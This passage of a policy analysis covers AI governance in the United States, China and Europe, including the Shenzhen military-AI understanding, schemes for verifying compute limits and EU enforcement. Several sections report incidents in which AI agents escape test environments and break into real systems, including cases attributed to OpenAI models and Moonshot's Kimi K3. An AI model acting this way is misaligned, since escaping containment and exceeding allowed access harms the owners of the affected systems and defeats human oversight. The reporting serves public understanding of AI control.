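Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Trump announced at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

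The Chinese account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against safety risks from AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report mentions neither military AI nor joint guardrails. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding that Bessent described.

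| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Matching statements from both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on SI and a channel for SI incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Nearly identical texts from both governments |
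| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Joint guardrails; human involvement in major military operations | AI should remain under human control | A general sentence in China's account; nothing on military AI |

Beijing may have accepted the military understanding and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have made a friendly exchange sound firmer than it was. Either way, the wording leaves open whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation once, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

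The understanding resembles Anthropic's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, except that elected leaders set this limit, as the Pentagon had argued they should. But in September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June meant to preserve human accountability in American law, but Congress has not passed them.

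Even if both militaries kept to the understanding, it would restrict only how they used AI. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead" and that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

### Pressing China while talking to it

The Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent, the rule's main advocate, also led the American side in the AI talks. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was signalling that cooperation on AI risk would not mean weaker chip controls. American officials said the controls were not up for negotiation. Remler expected the Chinese to raise the controls anyway, since they are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI.

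A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from Bessent's rule that Washington talks about shared risks while trying to keep China behind. But the rule may also have given him more freedom at home to negotiate, since a government under pressure from its own hawks may find talks easier once it has shown that it can be tough. Trump's officials disagreed about how hard to press China, and Trump himself had avoided confronting Xi over AI at their earlier meetings.

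China's commerce ministry said the rule broke the leaders' understandings, but Beijing did not walk away. On 24 November the ministry extended a pause on curbs on US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was showing "some patience" and still had many options, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Xi also has his own reasons to want calm before a party leadership congress in 2027.

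Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. But after Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on "reasonable regulations", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". These statements are consistent if he would accept a deal between the two leaders but not a global regulator. Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role, so the two governments also disagree about who should make the rules.

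Meeting his condition about value is harder than addressing his objection to global rules. An incident channel costs companies almost nothing, but a cap on computing power could reduce the share prices of chipmakers and developers within a day. Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to the third premise of the race argument.

The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, a critic of deregulation, argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system.

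The two militaries have stayed in contact separately. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

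### What checking a limit would take

Arms control negotiators have often limited what they could count, even when they cared more about something else. In their 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union capped launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could see launchers. That same year, governments agreed a convention banning biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union then built a huge secret programme. Satellites cannot see a model's capabilities, so a limit on AI development would probably have to apply to the chips and buildings that companies need to train models.

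Inspectors would start by counting chips. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register could begin at the factory and record each sale. The United States already has parts of such a system in Nvidia's tracking software and the new rule's checks on who uses overseas data centres. However, these measures let the United States monitor China but not the reverse, so a treaty would need a register that both sides could consult. The register would also need to cover Huawei's chips, which American export controls cannot track.

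The next step is to find the data centres. Satellites can detect construction, cooling equipment and heat, and the largest sites use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could then visit a building and compare its chips with the register.

Some of those chips will be outside both countries. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, The Straits Times reports. Inspectors would therefore also need permission from countries such as Malaysia.

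Counting chips shows only how much a country could train. To find out what it does train, inspectors would need evidence from inside the data centre. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get it:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose some snapshots and repeat a small part of the training. If the record is honest, they should get matching weights.
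4. Inspectors also track chip sales, so that nobody can gather enough unmonitored chips to train a large model elsewhere.

The third step is the most awkward, because a developer would have to let inspectors near its most valuable secrets. The two countries could repeat the calculations in a secure room that both had examined, and only a pass or fail result would leave the room. Engineers would first have to build equipment that both governments trusted, but there is little trust between them. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden tracking or shutdown functions. American companies would have similar fears about Chinese inspectors.

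To be useful, checks only need to catch a cheating country before it gains a decisive advantage. If inspectors discovered a secret project within three months, the honest side would lose about three months of progress, or more if the project moved unusually fast. The United States could absorb that loss if it started seven months ahead. China, which starts behind, would have less room for error and might ask for stricter checks.

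### Hidden sites and better algorithms

The most obvious objection is that a state could hide the chips it needs. An H200 can perform roughly 990 trillion operations per second at the precision developers often use for training. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in 90 days. That is less than 4% of the chips that the Commerce Department approved for China in the six months to May 2026. With cooling, they might draw 45 megawatts, which is ordinary for a heavy factory. A state could put them underground or on a military base where inspectors could not go.

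A hidden site would matter much less under a moderate cap on computing power than under a complete halt. The Institute for Progress expected smuggled chips to supply 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, which gives a rough idea of what a state might conceal. If both countries agreed to use half their computing power and China secretly added another 7%, it would have 57% instead of 50%. If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, as the Institute's earlier figures imply, the extra chips would gain China less than three weeks. Under a complete halt, AI development would continue only at the hidden site, and a long enough halt would give China the lead.

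Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they weaken any limit on hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need only 4,000 chips and about six megawatts in two years. Governments could lower the cap every year, but inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller sites. If the cap stayed fixed, even a country that complied would develop steadily more capable AI, so the agreement would slow development without stopping it.

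Changes in how companies train models also make detection harder. A conventional training run needs thousands of chips exchanging data quickly, which favours one large site. Companies can spread much of the work of reinforcement learning across separate sites, and from outside this work looks much like answering customers' questions. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so an inspector who looked only for large, tightly connected clusters would miss a growing share of training.

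These trends suggest that the best time to build a verification system is before countries agree on what to limit. Inspectors will later have to find, replace or watch from outside every chip sold without a way to record its work. Huawei's growing output will add many more such chips. American export controls worsen the problem by giving China a stronger reason to make chips that foreigners cannot count, but for now they also keep the total number of chips smaller, which makes a hidden stockpile harder to build.

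The system described here does not exist, and the two governments cannot yet define an incident, but this does not show that such a system is impossible. Governments that want a treaty spend years developing inspection methods, and neither Washington nor Beijing has made a comparable effort for AI.

### How a leader could show restraint

Checks can show that a state is keeping to a limit, but its rival also has to worry about what the state will later do with its lead. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a promise believable. A state can accept a loss in advance that it would not accept if it were bluffing, or it can arrange things so that breaking the promise later would hurt it. Words alone don't make a promise believable, because a state that meant to dominate its rival would say the same things.

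Most of the recent assurances from the United States and China have been statements rather than actions. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. China claims that it does not seek an all-powerful superintelligence and wants specialised systems for its industries. Neither statement would stop the government that made it from changing course. China's extension of the pause on mineral curbs is a better signal because China gave up an easy chance to retaliate, but it can still end the pause.

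A leading state could limit its own developers for a fixed period and let foreign experts verify the limit. It could also let a rival's testers examine a model before its own military used it, or register its largest data centres before its rival does. A law would bind the United States more firmly than a president's promise, which China has good reason to doubt after Washington's frequent reversals on chip sales. If Congress passed the SAFE AI draft and officials used its power to limit growth, Beijing could read the statute and watch companies comply or sue, although a later Congress could still repeal it.

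Each of these signals carries a risk. Letting a rival test a model reveals the model's capabilities, and if one state slows first, others may not follow. The United States has less to lose than China from taking that risk because it is ahead, as long as the step is small compared with its lead. A three-month limit would be enough of a sacrifice to make the signal credible, but it would use less than half of a seven-month lead.

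### Which agreements the two countries could check

| Agreement | What the other side could examine | Easiest way to cheat | Checkable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards for released models | The model itself | Keep a dangerous version private | Mostly |
| Reports of AI incidents | Attacks on its own systems | Hide accidents that stay inside a company | Partly |
| Ceiling on large data centres | Satellite images, and chips during visits | Use many small sites | Yes for the largest sites, if both allow visits |
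| Cap on computing power in a training run | Chip snapshots and training records | Use unregistered chips | Not yet |
| Limit on automated AI research | Work inside each company | Describe the work as something else | No |
| Human control of military AI | Very little | Change the software | No |

Standards for released models are the easiest to check. American testers have already examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which anyone can download, and the same tests would show whether a Chinese developer had kept a promise to block help with biological weapons. Chinese testers could do the same with American models if the companies gave them access. Abiri suggested something close to this for the next round of talks. Such standards would reduce the danger from misuse, but a company could still develop an uncontrollable model in private.

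A cap on the largest data centres is the closest thing to an actual limit on AI development that the two countries could verify with existing methods. Smaller hidden projects could escape it, so it would suit a moderate slowdown better than a ban. The fourth premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. It still holds for the limit that many advocates of pacing most want, a limit on AI systems that improve AI, because inspectors would have to follow the research itself. A government could agree to such a limit only if it trusted the other country or had inspectors working inside that country's companies.

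## China's government between control and competition

The first premise of the race argument is that China will not slow down. In some respects, Beijing already controls AI more tightly than Washington does. But its rules on chatbots are weak evidence that it would slow down unless they limit how capable a model can become. The goals of China's leaders also matter, because a government that wants better factories has less reason to refuse such limits than one racing to build superintelligence.

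### What the existing rules restrain

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Companies must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the mainland public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Under the accompanying technical standard, companies should write at least 2,000 test questions and make sure that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets, and nearly all concern the content of a model's answers.

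These rules let officials keep a product off the market, a power their American counterparts have mostly exercised through informal pressure. But the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the mainland public. A Chinese lab could therefore train a much more capable model and use it to build the next one, with neither step being assessed. The rules also wouldn't cover an accident like OpenAI's in July, which happened during an internal test.

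The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a person's character or offer emotional companionship. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human take over when someone talked of suicide. Companies can do both without making their models less capable.

More recently, in May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs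 the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first in the world.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it mainly restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Binding | Content of public services |
| AI safety governance frameworks (2024 and 2025) | Voluntary | Nothing directly; they describe risks, including loss of control |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Official policy | Behaviour of agents |
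| Rules on human-like services (July 2026) | Binding | Use |
| Export controls on AI technology (October 2026) | Draft, but exporters must already register | Transfers abroad |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Behaviour of agents |

None of the measures in force caps computing power, capabilities or automated AI research. The agent standard could come closest to a binding rule against catastrophic accidents, depending on whether it covers agents that a company uses only internally. In November officials were also planning standards covering development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports that gives no timetable.

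### Superintelligence or wide use

China's main AI strategy, "AI Plus", aims to get the technology widely used. A plan issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes AI Plus as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. The plan goes beyond putting today's models into factories, as it also includes AI for scientific discovery and automated research and development.

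In January 2026 Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and urged a whole-of-nation effort to remove the bottlenecks in Chinese technology. He also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, after an earlier building boom left data centres idle, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). He would probably worry less about spare computing power if he expected superintelligence within a few years.

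State investment also looks more like industrial policy than a crash programme. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) reports that it covers chips, models and consumer products. The latest phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, almost six times as much as the national AI fund set up in 2025. Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But local governments and state banks also support AI companies, so the state contributes more than the national funds.

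Some of the companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was access to chips, not money. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point toward self-improving superintelligence. Executives have reason to say such things to attract researchers and investors, but so do executives in California, whose statements people generally take seriously.

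Analysts disagree about how much of this ambition the leadership shares. Jacob Helberg, a member of the US commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, said in 2024 that China was racing towards it. Those who agree with him can cite a 2023 Politburo statement that urged attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, though the phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI such as today's chatbots. The publication Transformer argues that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. Beijing announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that is a different aim from being first to superintelligence.

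William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University have a third interpretation. They studied Wuhan, where the authorities are putting AI into industry and city services, and argued that this deployment could itself lead to AGI because systems would learn from the physical world. If they are right, a policy of wide use does not show that Beijing has rejected AGI. This route would still be slower and more visible than a secret project in a giant data centre.

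Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips is probably better evidence of how urgent it considers the AI race than any speech. Officials held Chinese companies back from buying H200s to protect the domestic chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. A government that thought the next two years would be decisive would have taken all the chips it could get. Beijing may have been less worried about forgoing them because its companies could still rent chips abroad, but it has not obviously relaxed its policy since Washington restricted those rentals in November.

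The evidence therefore suggests that the state mainly wants AI to be used widely across the economy, and that it is content to let several labs pursue AGI. That makes the first premise less certain but does not refute it. Factories and hospitals can use models well short of the frontier, so China could accept a cap and still get much of what it wants from AI Plus. But a cap that applied equally to both countries would also keep China in second place, a position its leaders have spent years trying to escape.

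### How American policy enters Chinese decisions

China's dependence on American hardware gives its officials a strong reason to want their own chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, and says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Washington has also changed its policy on chip sales several times, so Chinese planners could not safely depend on them even when they are legal.

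Security officials make the same case. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on 13 September about six risks from AI. In the fourth, he accused "certain countries" of using national security as a pretext to keep technology from others, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*. He also called for a platform to supervise AI safety and for more research on chips and other core technologies. Like many American officials, he sees security as a reason both to control AI more tightly and to develop more of it.

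Chinese readers also see American talk of a race presented as evidence of hostile intent. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, collected recent examples in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China won in AI. A deputy director of the CIA had described private Chinese technology companies as legitimate targets for spying. By Hu's account, a paper from the Center for a New American Security had suggested considering strikes on Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach AGI first.

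Hu acknowledged that Bessent may have been trying to win over Americans who oppose data centres near their homes, and that a think tank does not set policy. He still concluded that China should not expect the United States to follow rules. He wanted the two governments to keep talking while China prepared to retaliate against the worst the United States might do. American hawks reason about China in a similar way. Hu's response also shows how talk of sabotage, which some American strategists hope will deter a race, can give the other side another reason to hurry.

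American safety measures can look hostile too. Hu Dingkun's *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (2026), published in July in the science ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, described the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and its limits on the release of GPT-5.6 as "America first" applied to AI. Hu called them a way to keep foreigners from the best models in the name of safety. The Fable 5 order was easy to read this way because it barred people by nationality. A limit on training by American companies, regardless of who their customers were, would be harder to present as an attack on China.

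Beijing has since drafted restrictions of its own. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its export control list, with outright bans on 14. Companies already have to register such exports, including when they license a technology abroad or sell control of it to a foreign owner, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). What counts as exporting an AI model is less clear than what counts as exporting metal. If officials decided that releasing a model's weights counts as exporting it, they could restrict the open releases that helped Chinese companies win users abroad. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Xi's complaint in July that other countries were overstretching national security.

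### How Beijing received the calls to slow down

Chinese readers of Dario Amodei's 12 September essay found a proposal for a joint slowdown combined with a plan to keep China behind. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on remote access to foreign data centres. Two months later the Commerce Department had restricted remote access but no American slowdown had become law, so it appeared from Beijing that Washington had taken up only the part of the plan aimed at China.

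Within two days, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about the essay and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). *China Daily* called the support of Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the newspaper compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

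A *Global Times* commentary, which appeared in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" but conceded that rapid progress had brought a danger of losing control of AI and that all humanity shared the problem. It objected to the order of Amodei's steps, in which the United States would first widen its lead by cutting off China's supplies and only then negotiate. It argued that controlling the pace of progress would be meaningless if China were excluded.

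This objection is reasonable, since Amodei himself wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation. He could answer that China would have little reason to agree to a slowdown if it expected to catch up anyway. But none of these responses offered to slow Chinese developers on better terms. Beijing disputed who should set the rules and avoided discussing whether its own labs were going too fast.

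Chinese experts have been less dismissive of the risks than the editorials. Tse said Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they describe and rank them. Wang Yiwei, an international relations scholar at Renmin University, told a *Global Times* website in August that open models were the right path for China but brought safety risks that needed rules and cooperation (Suo Yanqi's *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”，专家：暴露了美方焦虑感，贼喊捉贼* (2026)). He was defending China against an American critic, so he had little to gain from conceding the risks.

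### Who wants safety measures and who resists

The cyberspace regulator has the most direct role in safety and has begun to discuss risks other than content. On 1 September Wang Lihong, one of its senior officials, warned of frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's models had done so in July. The Standard reported that in August Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, so Chinese regulators have to consider domestic models as well as American ones.

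The Ministry of State Security also warns about AI, but with its own priorities. The first of Chen's six risks was that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and threaten the political system. The second was cyberattacks, and here he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 17 September the ministry publicised a case of AI "hijacking" a website and secretly building an "underground forum", according to China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). The description resembles OpenAI's July accident. A security service that mainly fears subversion and foreign hackers may support strict supervision of Chinese models and still oppose any agreement that leaves American ones ahead.

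The Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In 2024, they and the policy scholar Xue Lan had joined Western researchers in asking governments to prepare for extreme risks from AI. They are highly respected in China, but no Chinese agency has publicly adopted a prohibition.

Chinese companies rarely criticize regulators in public, so resistance is easier to see in how draft rules change. In April 2023 the regulator proposed requiring AI-generated content to be true and accurate. Under the final rules three months later, companies only had to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and models not offered to the public were given the exemption. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Officials who wanted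 growth could have made these changes without any lobbying, because the ministries that write safety rules are also responsible for economic results.

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but they would probably be more reluctant to accept limits on open models. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and they win users by offering free models. Supporters argue that openness helps defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models were less useful. But anyone who downloads an open model can modify it and pass it on with little oversight.

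### What outsiders cannot observe

Outsiders know much less about these arguments in China than about those in Washington. They have no court records like those in Anthropic's case, no election filings that show which company paid whom, and no hearings where a minister has to answer opponents. State media print what the party permits, so the editorials' unanimous criticism of Amodei does not mean that officials agreed. Outsiders also cannot see what reviewers ask during security assessments, how much computing power the military uses for AI, or whether any lab has a secret instruction to build AGI.

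The lack of public evidence for a crash programme is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. A very large programme would be hard to hide, but a modest one might go unnoticed. Beijing also struggles to understand Washington, despite all the published records. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because China saw an internal fight and did not know whom to talk to.

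### Xi's calls for human control

Xi made his fullest appeal on 17 July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). Some domestic policy matches these calls. Under the May policy, developers should detect and block misbehaving agents and leave final decisions to users, and Chen's supervision platform would provide some of the monitoring. But China has published no level of danger at which a developer must stop training, and it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

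"Human control" is also vague enough to suit a one-party state. The party has always wanted control over any technology that shapes opinion, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss the party's leaders is under human control in one sense. The party's concern about runaway AI may still be sincere, because a party that tolerates no rival centre of power has more reason than most governments to fear a system nobody can command. But it could ease much of this fear through censorship and supervision, without slowing research.

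The appeal has diplomatic uses. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) puts the demand for human control in the same point as the complaint about overstretched national security, Beijing's usual criticism of American chip controls. Xi also wanted an important role for the United Nations, and he announced 5,000 training places for developing countries and a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries and a headquarters in Shanghai. He could present China as responsible and generous while Trump was rejecting safety rules, without placing any burden on Chinese labs.

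Xi's public position can still help people who want more than he intended. Chinese officials who favour a strict agent standard can now quote him to support it, and American negotiators can ask how he means to keep humans in control of Chinese companies' unreleased models. A standard that applied to those models would be much better evidence of restraint than another speech, because it would constrain China's own developers.

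## The European Union and the United Kingdom

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom leads in frontier AI, so if either slowed its own developers for a year, the gap between American and Chinese models would hardly change. European officials fear that they will depend on foreign models they can't control. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law.

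European rules on frontier AI therefore apply mostly to American companies. A government that softens them may fear falling further behind, want to please Washington, or be helping a domestic company. These motives are easy to confuse, but each would lead to different exemptions. A government trying to catch up would lighten the rules for everyone who builds or uses AI. One trying to please Washington would lighten them for American developers first, and one helping a domestic company would exempt companies of that size.

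### Mistral and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that products like ChatGPT run on. In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first.

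Mistral, a Paris start-up then seven months old, held a similar position. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, warned that the Act could kill the company. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, lobbied in Berlin. President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

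France, Germany and Italy were probably not trying to please Washington, because President Biden had just imposed reporting rules of his own. It is harder to separate the effect of lobbying from the fear of dependence, because Mistral presented itself as the way to end Europe's dependence. Italy joined France and Germany even though it had no comparable company, which suggests that lobbying by national champions was not the only cause.

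The three governments lost on their main demand. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, and extra ones for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The threshold is a tenth of California's, but it was high enough to leave out the models Mistral had then released. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. Some members of the Parliament felt deceived, because they had heard Mistral described as Europe's answer to the American giants. Lighter rules for Mistral would have helped Microsoft too, though the deal does not prove that Microsoft was behind the lobbying.

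National governments also secured an exemption for AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. They argued that the EU treaties leave national security to them, and France pressed the point hard. A model on general sale stays under the Act even if an army also buys it. A version built only for security agencies, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, would probably be exempt.

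### The code of practice and the Omnibus

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only broadly, so the Commission asked independent experts to set out the details in a voluntary code of practice. Companies lobbied over every draft. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that the largest developers got separate workshops with the experts. The US mission to the EU urged the Commission in April 2025 not to adopt the draft. The code missed its 2 May deadline, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *ai act deadline missed as eu gpai code delayed until august*, and the Commission published it on 10 July.

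The final code kept a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying it went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses still has to obey the Act, so American pressure seems to have achieved little beyond perhaps some delay.

European companies lobbied with more success. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Mistral and the Dutch machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. That November the Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards companies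 needed were not ready. The *Financial Times* reported pressure from Washington as well as from technology companies.

The Commission delayed the high-risk duties, which fall on banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe, but kept the frontier duties, which fall mainly on American developers, on schedule. Fear of falling behind and lobbying by European industry therefore explain the Omnibus better than a wish to please Washington above all, which would have led the Commission to delay the frontier duties instead. The package also tightened the law in one respect, with a ban on "nudification" apps that began to apply on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

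### How Brussels has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

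The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). American developers therefore have no grounds to complain that the Act handicaps them in Europe against Chinese competitors.

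After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that her officials had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Brussels had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen said developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

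The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only sent questions by early December.

Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and a case would test this. The Act exempts research, and the July attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during that research. If the courts agree, Brussels would have some of the authority over internal testing that the SAFE AI draft would give American officials. Otherwise, a developer could run a dangerous model privately for months before the European rules applied to it.

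Virkkunen draws a different conclusion from competition than most American officials do. She said that global competitive pressure creates a clear danger that companies will sell products they haven't tested enough, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the race narrative, chairs the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the Act, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). But formal proceedings would anger President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. The coming months will therefore test Washington's influence on Brussels better than the Omnibus did.

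### Britain from Bletchley to Paris

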